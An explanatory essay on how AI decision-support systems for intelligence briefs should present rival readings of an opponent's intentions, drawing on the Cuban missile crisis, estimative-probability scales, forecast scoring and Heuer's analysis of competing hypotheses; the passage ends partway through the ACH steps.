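# How AI decision support should present competing readings of an adversary's intentions

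## Why an opponent's intentions can be read in several ways

AI decision support is software that informs or advises people but leaves the decision to them. Much of the newer software runs on language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions in prose, and intelligence services have begun to use them in writing assessments. One of the main things a government wants from an assessment is a judgment of what a foreign opponent intends. In a crisis, the leader gets that judgment in a brief, a short summary by an aide, an agency or a machine, and may have only hours to act on it. The evidence usually fits more than one reading, or explanation of what the opponent wants and who on its side is deciding.

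People who build and study these systems disagree about what the brief should contain when the readings diverge. Some want a single estimate, with the kind of probability that has proved reliable in past cases. Others would print the rival explanations side by side or have a separate advocate argue for each. Some would keep machines out of judgments of intent altogether. The dispute rests on the older problem of how to tell what an opponent wants, which political scientists and intelligence officers worked on for decades before language models existed.

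### Capability and intention

Capability is what an opponent is able to do, and much of it is visible. Missiles need launchers, roads and crews, and aircraft can photograph them. Analysts still make mistakes. When the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its analysts seriously underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. The National Security Archive (2008), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the analysts also failed to identify the bunkers that held the nuclear warheads, although they had photographs of the bunkers. A better look at the photographs could have corrected these errors.

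Intentions are harder to read because analysts have to infer them. In his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis described a state's intentions as the ways it expects to act across a wide range of circumstances. On this account, an intention is a set of conditional plans, many of them vague, for what the opponent would do if the other side attacked, backed down or waited. These plans can change in an afternoon without any missile being moved, and the opposing leader may not have decided yet what to do.

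The same weapon can also serve opposite purposes. In *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev (1962) made this argument during the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that cannons are defensive when they guard a frontier and offensive when an army masses them to clear the way for infantry, and that the same holds for nuclear missiles. The argument served Khrushchev, who wanted Kennedy to accept that the missiles in Cuba were there for defense. It is still a fair point, because Kennedy could not have learned the missiles' purpose by counting launchers.

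### Expansion or fear

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis set out two accounts of how governments misjudge each other. In the deterrence model, the opponent wants to expand, and firmness restrains it. If a government conciliates such an opponent, the opponent learns that it can take more at little risk. In the spiral model, the opponent is mainly afraid. Threats confirm its fear, it arms or lashes out, and the government that made the threats takes this as proof of the hostility it suspected. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Jervis's chapter, in both models a government adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply.

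Notes on Jervis's later article *War and Misperception* at adambrown.info use the two world wars to illustrate the models. They treat the First as a case of states exaggerating one another's hostility when they could have bridged their differences, and the Second as a case of aggressors underestimating how willing their opponents were to fight. Jervis also wrote in the article that misperception in the last stages of a deep conflict can lead leaders to think war is inevitable, and so to see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction.

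Expansionist and frightened states do many of the same things, such as building up forces, moving missiles closer, denouncing the other side and refusing inspections. These acts are poor evidence for choosing between the models, however alarming they are. Analysts call evidence *diagnostic* when it is more probable under one reading than under another, and much of the evidence that arrives in a crisis is not diagnostic.

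This example uses hypothetical figures to show why the choice of model matters so much to the person who must act. A leader can be firm or conciliatory, and the table gives the risk that the opponent attacks in each case.

| Policy | If the opponent is expansionist | If the opponent is fearful | If each reading is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Conciliation | 50% | 10% | 30% |

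The last column averages the risk of attack under the two readings, giving each equal weight. For firmness, half of 10% plus half of 50% is 30%, and conciliation has the same average because its two risks are reversed. A brief that put the risk of attack at 30% would therefore be perfectly calibrated but would not help the leader choose a policy. If the leader could find out which reading is correct, the right policy would carry a risk of 10% in either case, which is 20 percentage points lower.

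In this example, if *p* is the probability that the opponent is expansionist, firmness carries a risk of 0.5 − 0.4*p* and conciliation a risk of 0.1 + 0.4*p*. Because the table is symmetric, the two risks are equal only when *p* is one half. At *p* = 0.7, firmness is clearly better, with a risk of 22% against 38%. A separate figure for each policy therefore does guide the choice when the evidence leans one way. The estimate is useless when the leader gets a single number and the two readings are equally likely.

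Imperfect information also helps. Starting from even odds, a source that identifies the right reading four times out of five would reduce the risk to 18% (0.8 × 10% plus 0.2 × 50%). A leader who sees both readings may also look for a third policy that does tolerably under each, which the 30% figure alone would give no reason to do. If some mixture of firmness and reassurance carried a 20% risk under either reading, it would be less risky than both pure policies for any *p* between 0.25 and 0.75.

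### Who on the other side is deciding

Jervis's two models treat the opponent as one actor with one motive. But different people within a government can make decisions, so an analyst has to ask who chose the act as well as why. One leader may be in control. Rival factions may be pulling policy in different directions, so that successive messages come from different people. Or local commanders may be acting alone, with national leaders learning of it afterwards.

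What an event means depends on who controls the opponent's forces. Suppose those forces shoot down a reconnaissance plane. If one leader controls them, the shot is a deliberate signal, and ignoring it may invite another. If factions are competing for control, the shot may be part of their rivalry, and a harsh reply could strengthen whichever faction wanted a confrontation. If a colonel fired on his own authority, the leader may be as alarmed as the country that lost the plane, and a reprisal would punish him for a decision he didn't make. Combining these three possibilities with the two motives gives at least six readings of the same event.

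Several well-known habits of mind lead people to settle on one of the six readings too early. *Mirror imaging* is assuming that an opponent reasons as one would oneself. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek out, and give more credit to, evidence for what one already believes. Jervis's 1968 hypotheses include a similar tendency in states, which MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes as slowness to absorb facts that clash with leaders' existing beliefs. The same list includes the tendency to exaggerate how centralized, disciplined and coordinated other states are. This is probably because officials see their own side's confusion every day but see mostly the finished actions of the other side.

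That last error may get worse as AI spreads. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts found Chinese intentions very hard to interpret once they had reason to think an AI system might be choosing China's moves with no human in the loop. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect leaders to assume the designers intended such a system's risky behavior, when it could just as easily be a malfunction. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the adversary's weapon was AI-enabled than when only a human operator was involved.

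### 27 October 1962

Saturday, 27 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, shows nearly all of this, and unusually, records from both sides are now open. Kennedy had announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba on 22 October and was consulting a group of advisers, the Executive Committee (ExComm), whose meetings he taped. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) is an annotated transcript of that Saturday's discussions. McGeorge Bundy, who transcribed the tapes, had been Kennedy's national security adviser and was one of the main speakers.

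Khrushchev had sent two letters. A messenger brought the first, which was private, to the American embassy in Moscow on the afternoon of the 26th. It is long and emotional, and compares the crisis to a rope in which both men were pulling a knot of war tighter. Khrushchev offered to declare that Soviet ships would carry no arms to Cuba. If the United States promised not to invade, he wrote, the need for Soviet military specialists on the island "would disappear". He did not write that he would remove the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, reread the letter during the day and called it "twelve pages of fluff", not a contract that anyone could sign. The offer to remove the missiles had been raised in an unofficial message. Alexander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official whom Americans took to be a senior KGB officer, had asked the journalist John Scali whether Washington would pledge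 not to invade in return for their withdrawal.

The second letter came over the radio on the 27th, while the committee was meeting. According to excerpts compiled by the State Department, Khrushchev now stated plainly that he would remove the weapons the Americans considered offensive, on the condition that the United States remove its "analogous means" from Turkey. He meant the Jupiter missiles, which the United States had placed there under a NATO decision.

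Why had the terms changed overnight? Bundy and Blight's transcript contains at least five answers.

- Hard-line colleagues had overruled Khrushchev. One speaker concluded that there "must have been an overruling in Moscow", and Blight credits this reading to Bundy. Llewellyn Thompson, the committee's Soviet specialist, supplied support for it: Khrushchev had written the first letter himself and sent it without clearances.
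- Khrushchev had misread signals from the West. Thompson noted that the Austrian foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, had raised the Turkish missiles in a speech, and that the columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed a trade in the *Washington Post*. Moscow might have taken both for hints from Washington. Someone else wondered whether the Russians had put Kreisky up to it.
- The Soviet government was running two tracks, a private one to settle and a public one to create pressure and confusion.
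- Khrushchev was haggling. Vice President Lyndon Johnson suggested that he might be asking for more to see whether he could get it, knowing that he could return to his first offer.
- The public letter was simply the new Soviet position. Kennedy held this view for most of the day, and thought that Khrushchev could hardly retreat from terms he had broadcast to the world.

The first four readings differ a good deal as history, but they differed less for the decision at hand. Under each of them, Khrushchev might still settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, so answering his first letter was worth trying. Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about whether Khrushchev would remove the missiles from Cuba without a concession on Turkey. Kennedy doubted it, and he dreaded that a misjudgment would lead to war over obsolete missiles in Turkey that most of the world would think he should have traded. When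 Kennedy said the United States would have to take its weapons out of Turkey, Thompson answered, "I don't agree, Mr. President." Thompson thought that what mattered to Khrushchev was being able to say he had saved Cuba and stopped an invasion.

Thompson had better grounds than most for an opinion, having just finished five years as ambassador in Moscow, where he had long and often frank conversations with Khrushchev. *The Kremlinologist*, a biography by his daughters (Thompson and Thompson, 2018), attributes his ability to anticipate Khrushchev's reactions to that experience. It also describes a judgment in which he let one striking conversation guide him. At their farewell meeting that summer, Khrushchev had spoken explosively, at least five times, of signing a peace treaty that would cut off Western access to West Berlin. In October, Thompson argued that Berlin was the main reason for sending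 the missiles to Cuba. His daughters note in hindsight that Khrushchev had ended the conversation by postponing the treaty until after the American elections, and perhaps longer.

Late in the afternoon, news arrived that a surface-to-air missile had destroyed an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. "This is much of an escalation by them, isn't it?" Kennedy asked. He wanted to know how to reconcile the shot with the previous night's letter and an apparent change of orders. McNamara did not know how to interpret it. John McCone, the director of the CIA, spoke of a new order in defiance of Khrushchev's public statements. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department reasoned that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might fire on impulse, but that for a Russian crew to fire from a missile site "is not any accident". The vice president raised the possibility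 that "some crazy Russian captain" might be trigger-happy, but he was worrying about planned night flights with flares, not explaining the loss of the U-2.

By evening Thompson had linked the two events. He told Kennedy that the Soviets had "upped the price, and they've upped the action", and that the way to bring them back was to increase American pressure and leave Turkey out of the reply. Earlier he had said he was inclined to destroy one missile site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already recommended a large air strike by Monday, followed by an invasion.

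The JFK Library records that Kennedy resisted pressure for immediate action against the missile sites, and that the committee chose to answer the friendlier first letter and ignore the second. That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy began with the lost plane and warned that the military was demanding permission to return fire. He also secretly assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would eventually leave Turkey. The next day Khrushchev announced that he was dismantling the missiles and shipping them home.

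### What the Soviet records showed

In 1987 Blight still called the connection between the two letters a mystery. Notes from the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's ruling body, were released later and have cleared up most of it. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962) shows that Khrushchev was already stepping back on 25 October, when he decided to recall ships carrying longer-range missiles. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records the argument on the 27th that the Americans had probably thought better of an invasion, and that if the Soviet Union could get the bases in Turkey and Pakistan removed in return for its missiles, "then we will end up victorious". The notes list everyone present as supporting Khrushchev's proposal, and he then dictated the letter himself.

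So nobody had overruled Khrushchev. Johnson's guess about haggling fits the notes best. They do not mention Kreisky or Lippmann, so they neither support nor rule out the idea that Western hints had encouraged Khrushchev. The notes are terse, and because Khrushchev dominated the body, a record of unanimity cannot show what his colleagues kept to themselves. But they are strong evidence about who was behind the second letter, which is what the committee had asked. They are less clear about motive. The same few lines contain a belief that the Americans had meant to "settle accounts with Cuba" and a hope of coming out ahead. They show both fear and opportunism in one meeting, which is awkward for any analyst who expects an opponent to fit one of Jervis's models.

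Khrushchev was also judging American intentions from thin evidence. The Presidium notes record the view that an American attack was unlikely but could not be ruled out. A few hours later in Washington, the Joint Chiefs were asking for a strike within two days.

Soviet generals in Cuba decided to shoot down the U-2 without approval from Moscow. General Leonid Garbuz, deputy commander of the Soviet forces there, later described the decision in an account published by the National Security Archive. His superior, General Issa Pliyev, had asked the defense ministry more than once for permission to shoot down American spy planes and had received no answer. Garbuz and the air defense commander, General Stepan Grechko, feared that the U-2 had photographed their missile positions. They tried several times to find Pliyev and failed, and they had no time to reach Moscow. Grechko said, "Well, let's take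 responsibility ourselves."

Garbuz was recalling events long afterwards, but documents from the time agree with him on the main points. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) reported the shootdown on the morning of the 28th and gave the same motive, keeping the photographs out of American hands. That afternoon, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because a peaceful agreement was taking shape. This criticism indicates that Moscow had not ordered the attack.

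U. Alexis Johnson had been right that the shot was no accident, but he and his colleagues mostly overlooked the possibility that Soviet officers had fired deliberately without orders from Moscow. The timing misled them further. The Presidium had scheduled the broadcast of the second letter, which made a harsher demand, for 5:00 p.m. Moscow time, and Malinovsky reported that the plane was lost, with its pilot, at 6:20 p.m. Johnson and his colleagues would have needed unusual discipline to treat the two events as unrelated. Khrushchev had even written in the second letter that the missiles in Cuba were in the hands of Soviet officers and that this excluded any accidental use.

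Thompson's advice is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. As he predicted, Khrushchev accepted a settlement that made no public mention of Turkey. But in a private letter the same day, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), Khrushchev acknowledged what Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin about the Turkish bases. Washington gave this private assurance along with its public pledge, so the outcome doesn't show whether the pledge alone would have been enough. Thompson was also wrong about the U-2 shootdown, or at least wrong that it was part of a single Soviet plan, and the site he was inclined to bomb had a Soviet crew.

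### How a language model arrives at one answer

If an aide had asked a language model on the evening of the 27th why the Soviet terms had changed, it might well have produced a clear paragraph saying that hard-liners had overruled Khrushchev, with the uncleared first letter and the attack on the U-2 as evidence. Every fact in the paragraph would have been correct, but the conclusion would have been false. Language models can easily produce such replies because of the way they generate text.

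A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after the words "Khrushchev changed his terms because", the text would continue with the hard-liners 45% of the time, haggling 35% and something else 20%. If it continues with the hard-liners, every later token depends on that explanation, and the rest of the paragraph tends to support it. The reader sees only this explanation and isn't told that the alternatives had a combined probability of 55%.

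Asking again may produce a different answer if the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If it always takes the most probable token, it will tend to repeat its first answer, and the repetition adds no evidence. The 45% in the illustration is the probability of a wording, not the probability that hard-liners prevailed. It depends on the training text, so the wording of an explanation can be very probable because many writers have copied it from one another.

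Developers first train a model on large quantities of text, then on examples and ratings of good answers. If direct and complete replies get higher ratings, the model produces more of them. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer. That reasoning may include several explanations, and the final answer can still leave most of them out. Models give one answer by default, but a user can ask for three explanations, and a developer can build a system that always gives three.

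### Where intelligence services use these models

The most detailed public survey of early AI use in intelligence analysis is *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. By September 2024 the CIA had deployed its own chatbot. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, was working with a company to generate maps with AI in near real time, and the intelligence community's research agency was funding an assistant to help analysts with reasoning and sourcing. None of these projects yet ran at scale or across all of an analyst's work. Many managers had banned language models or limited them to narrow tasks such as summarizing documents, because of the models' technical faults and a lack of clear legal guidance.

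SCSP thought this caution was reasonable at the time but unwise as a long-term plan. It expected the services to put more sophisticated systems into production within 12 to 18 months, or by early 2026. It also expected later models to move from routine work such as translation toward answering policymakers' questions directly. One of its examples was an analyst using AI to help forecast Russia's next moves in Ukraine, which is a question about intentions. Models have since improved about as quickly as SCSP predicted, and the CIA has built chatbots that imitate foreign leaders. Secrecy makes it much harder to establish how much a model contributes to any given assessment in late 2026.

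Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan exercise suggests how top decision-makers might respond to such a system. They gave the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain the likely consequences. The experts first wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and then to check it against the human specialists in the room. This took time they would hardly have had in a real blockade. One participant compared the system to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh worried that an analyst might hesitate to contradict it.

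## The view that leaders need one calibrated estimate

On this view, a brief should give the leader one judgment with a probability, from an analyst or system whose past probabilities have matched events. Most of its proponents come from intelligence work or forecasting research. They reason that the leader has to choose, and that the choice usually depends on how likely something is, even if nobody writes the likelihood down.

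### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint assessment for senior officials, on the chance that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They wrote that they could not tell what the Kremlin would do, but that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had reviewed the text, described what happened next in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

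A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he had in mind about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest in between.

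Suppose a precaution, such as sending arms to Yugoslavia, costs 20 units and would avert a loss of 50 if the attack came. If the attack has probability *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50*p*, so the precaution is worth its cost when *p* is above 20/50, or 40%. A reader who took "serious possibility" to mean 20% would expect to lose 10 by doing nothing and would save the money, while one who took it to mean 80% would expect to lose 40 and would send the arms. In general, the threshold for acting is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it averts.

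Ten years later, a similar misunderstanding helped to launch the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success of the plan to land Cuban exiles at about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

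Kent proposed tying a few words to numbers. He and a colleague first tried eleven grades of likelihood, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they settled on five. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. Kent reserved "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. To show how easily readers misread an estimate, he used the sentence "It is unlikely that Castro will attempt to shoot down a U-2", which on his scale left a one-in-four chance that Castro would.

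Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up trying to get the whole community to accept a fixed vocabulary.

### The American and British scales

American and British agencies now have official scales of the kind Kent wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common rules for US intelligence agencies, sets out the American scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, known as the probability yardstick.

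| ICD 203 terms | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
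| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

A 42% chance of attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American term is less useful to a leader who should act above 40%, because "unlikely" covers probabilities on both sides of that threshold. The British scale has a break just below 40%, but a leader with a threshold of 65% would have the same problem with "likely". No set of bands can suit every decision, because thresholds depend on the consequences of acting and of not acting, which the analyst often doesn't know.

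The British guidance recommends words over numbers because a figure such as 55% might look too exact for judgments that mostly lack quantitative data. But *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2012) argues that analysts must already estimate a probability to choose the right word on a scale, so they might as well report it. If the figure is rough, an analyst can write "about 55%" or give a range.

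Not all practitioners want more precision. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four. The analyst, who wrote and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that very few used the official scale, and says analysts mostly write "likely" or "unlikely" without consulting the percentages.

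### Likelihood and confidence

Both governments also distinguish the likelihood of an event from analytic confidence, which is how well founded the judgment is. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. An analyst who knows almost nothing about an opponent might put the chance of attack at 50% with low confidence, while anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

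The two 50% estimates call for the same choice if the leader has to act at once. They differ if the leader can wait, because one good source might move the estimate of an attack to 10% or 90%, while more study of the coin will not change its estimate. Low confidence is therefore a reason to collect more information or choose a reversible step, not a sign that the event is unlikely.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that an analyst can always condense a range of probabilities into a single figure. If an analyst thinks that 40% and 80% are equally good estimates, the figure to compare with the threshold is their average, 60%. The width of the range belongs in the statement of confidence.

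Analysts have often failed to distinguish likelihood from confidence. In a 2007 estimate on Iran, they judged "with moderate confidence" that Tehran had not restarted its nuclear weapons program. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that readers could not tell whether this meant a 20% or a 60% chance that the program was running. The estimate's key judgments used "confidence" in this way 19 times.

ICD 203 now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University trace the rule to guidance from 2013, which followed complaints from senior readers. Writing in about 2019, they report that confusion over the two measures continued, partly because the quality of the evidence affects both. In their example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then expresses low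 confidence in that judgment, which makes no sense. Weak evidence should keep a probability away from 0% and 100%, so the two measures are only partly independent.

### Keeping score

A number also lets others check the analyst's record. Analysts are *calibrated* if the events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. One case proves little, because if an analyst gives an attack a 70% chance and it doesn't come, the analyst may have judged badly or been unlucky.

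Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In this hypothetical example, three analysts each forecast the same ten possible attacks, five of which took place.

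| Analyst | Forecasts | Attacks that took place | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the other five | 0.16 |
| C | 100% for B's first five, 0% for the other five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the other five | 0.20 |

Forecasters A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts are more useful because they separate the likely attacks from the unlikely ones. Forecaster C sorts the cases exactly as B does but scores worse because its forecasts are stated as certainties.

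How analysts are scored affects what they write. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticize the common idea of judging analysts by a "batting average", or share of correct calls. Suppose an analyst in 2012 believed that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had a 60% chance of surviving the year. If the analyst earned points equal to the probability placed on whatever happened, reporting 60% would earn 0.52 points on average, while flatly predicting survival would earn 0.60, so the method would reward false certainty. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for flatly predicting survival, so the analyst does best by reporting the true belief.

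People who make these estimates have a mixed record. David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East and found them somewhat underconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence in a much larger group, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 58% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

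The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the Canadian forecasts came from an intelligence unit's analytic work, while the officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions from intuition. A leader's staff with only hours to work in a crisis may be closer to the survey conditions. Friedman also gave a randomly chosen group of officials two minutes of reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, but it is still worse than answering 50% every time.

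Supporters of this view conclude that agencies should record probabilities, score them and show analysts the results. Most agencies do not do this systematically. The same reasoning applies to decision support systems. Developers can test a language model on thousands of questions with known answers and build a longer record than any analyst has.

### What rounding costs

Philosophers and economists, including John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, doubted that anyone could give meaningful probabilities to unique events, and every international crisis is unique in some way. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note the counterargument that the same is true of all events, and that whether an event counts as unique depends on which cases it is compared with. Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting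 tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community's research agency. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) recommends such tournaments as a cure for vague predictions.

The tournament let researchers test whether precise numbers carry information. If the difference between 60% and 70% were only false precision, rounding the forecasts would not make them less accurate. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from 2011 to 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band that contained it and scored the forecasts again. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of participants in each year.

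| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we judge" or its absence | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding made the average score worse in every row. The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their original errors were tiny. The ability to make fine distinctions did not depend on education or numeracy once the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy. It was greater among people who had received an hour's training in probability or had worked in teams.

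The loss from the official American bands is nevertheless small for ordinary forecasters, and smaller still near even odds, where readings of an adversary are most likely to be in dispute. With seven equal bands, superforecasters lost 86% on their most extreme forecasts but only 2% on those near even odds. The calculation also assumes that every reader takes a word to mean the middle of its official band, but Kent's colleagues differed by up to 60 percentage points over one phrase. In a crisis, the better arguments for giving a number are that people misread words and that a band can straddle the leader's threshold.

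The tournament questions were also easier to settle than most questions about intentions. Each had a clear yes-or-no answer, which was known on average 76 days after the forecast. Participants forecast events but did not judge what a foreign leader wanted or who had given an order. Friedman and colleagues expected judgments about the present to be, if anything, easier than forecasts, but they had no data to test this.

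### When one number hides two readings

Critics object that a single number, like the 30% risk of attack in the earlier example, can hide readings that call for opposite policies. Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that one probability for one outcome makes a poor brief. They examined 379 declassified NIEs from 1964 to 1994 and found that 200 discussed a single possibility without explaining any alternative. Only 16 used any numbers to express probability.

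Only one estimate, *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR* (1990), gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes. It described four scenarios for the next year, each with two or three short explanatory points and a rough probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser use this format as their model. They regard the full set of probabilities as the estimate, "a single hypothesis about the way uncertainty is spread across multiple possibilities". An unlikely scenario is still included if its consequences would be grave.

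To answer the critics, an analyst would estimate the probability of each reading and then, for each reading, the probability of the outcome under each policy. Multiplying each reading's probability by the probability of the outcome under that reading, and adding the results, gives one figure per policy. The probabilities of the readings must add up to 100%, so an analyst who raises one has to lower another. Writers who only list several explanations can avoid weighing them and leave that to the leader.

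This reply meets the objection, but it weakens the claim to be calibrated. A leader follows only one policy, so nobody learns how the opponent would have responded to the others. The probabilities of the readings are also hard to score because the evidence can take decades to emerge, as it did with the notes showing who was behind Khrushchev's second letter. An analyst or a model can build a record on questions that resolve quickly, but the leader has to assume that the same skill carries over to judgments of motive and control. Friedman's survey gives this assumption some support, since officials were overconfident to a similar degree about current facts and future events, but it did not test whether they could tell a frightened opponent from an ambitious one.

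### The brief for 27 October 1962

Kennedy's advisers had at least five explanations for the change in Khrushchev's terms. A brief in the style of the 1990 estimate would group them by what they implied about Turkey, since the decision depended on that. It would then compare the replies under discussion, with a separate column for the private assurance Robert Kennedy gave that evening. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

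> If the president pledges not to invade Cuba and does not mention Turkey, there is about a 45% chance that Khrushchev will agree by Wednesday to remove the missiles. If the president also offers publicly to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, the chance is about 80%. The president must decide whether the extra 35 points are worth the damage to NATO.

| Reading of the second letter | Probability | Chance of agreement: pledge alone | Chance of agreement: pledge and public trade |
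|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev is in control and is haggling | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Khrushchev is in control and will insist on Turkey | 30% | 25% | 80% |
| Colleagues have overruled Khrushchev | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| Some other explanation | 10% | 45% | 60% |
| All readings, weighted by probability | 100% | 45% | 80% |

> There is about a 65% chance that Moscow ordered today's attack on the U-2, a 25% chance that Soviet officers in Cuba fired without orders, and a 10% chance of some other explanation. The chance that Soviet forces attack somewhere outside Cuba within a week is about 40% if American aircraft strike Cuba on Monday, and about 5% if the president sends either reply and holds fire. We have low confidence in these estimates. We have the full text of both letters but no source inside the Soviet leadership, and events are moving quickly. A private message returning to the terms of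 the first letter would make haggling much more likely. A second attack on an American plane would make us less sure that Khrushchev is in control.

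## The view that a brief should set rival explanations side by side

Some intelligence officers and computer scientists would build the brief around the rival explanations, printing each one with the evidence for and against it. They would treat probabilities as secondary or leave them out, because a table of the analysts' probabilities doesn't show a leader which facts produced the figures or which new fact would overturn them. Their main argument is that confirmation bias leads analysts to settle on one explanation too early, and that a leader who sees only the conclusion has no way to notice.

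### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA officer, thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they find some, even though the same evidence often supports other answers too. The best-known procedure for resisting this habit is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, or ACH, which Heuer developed for analysts with especially difficult problems and described in a chapter of the same name in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Few people can keep five explanations in mind and compare each with every report, so Heuer had analysts do the comparison on paper.

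1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people from different backgrounds, and judge none of them yet.
2. List the important evidence and arguments. Include assumptions about how the opponent behaves, and anything one would expect to see but hasn't seen.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, asking how well the item fits each hypothesis.
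4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and set aside evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. Prefer whichever has the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favor.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion rests, and ask what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favorite.
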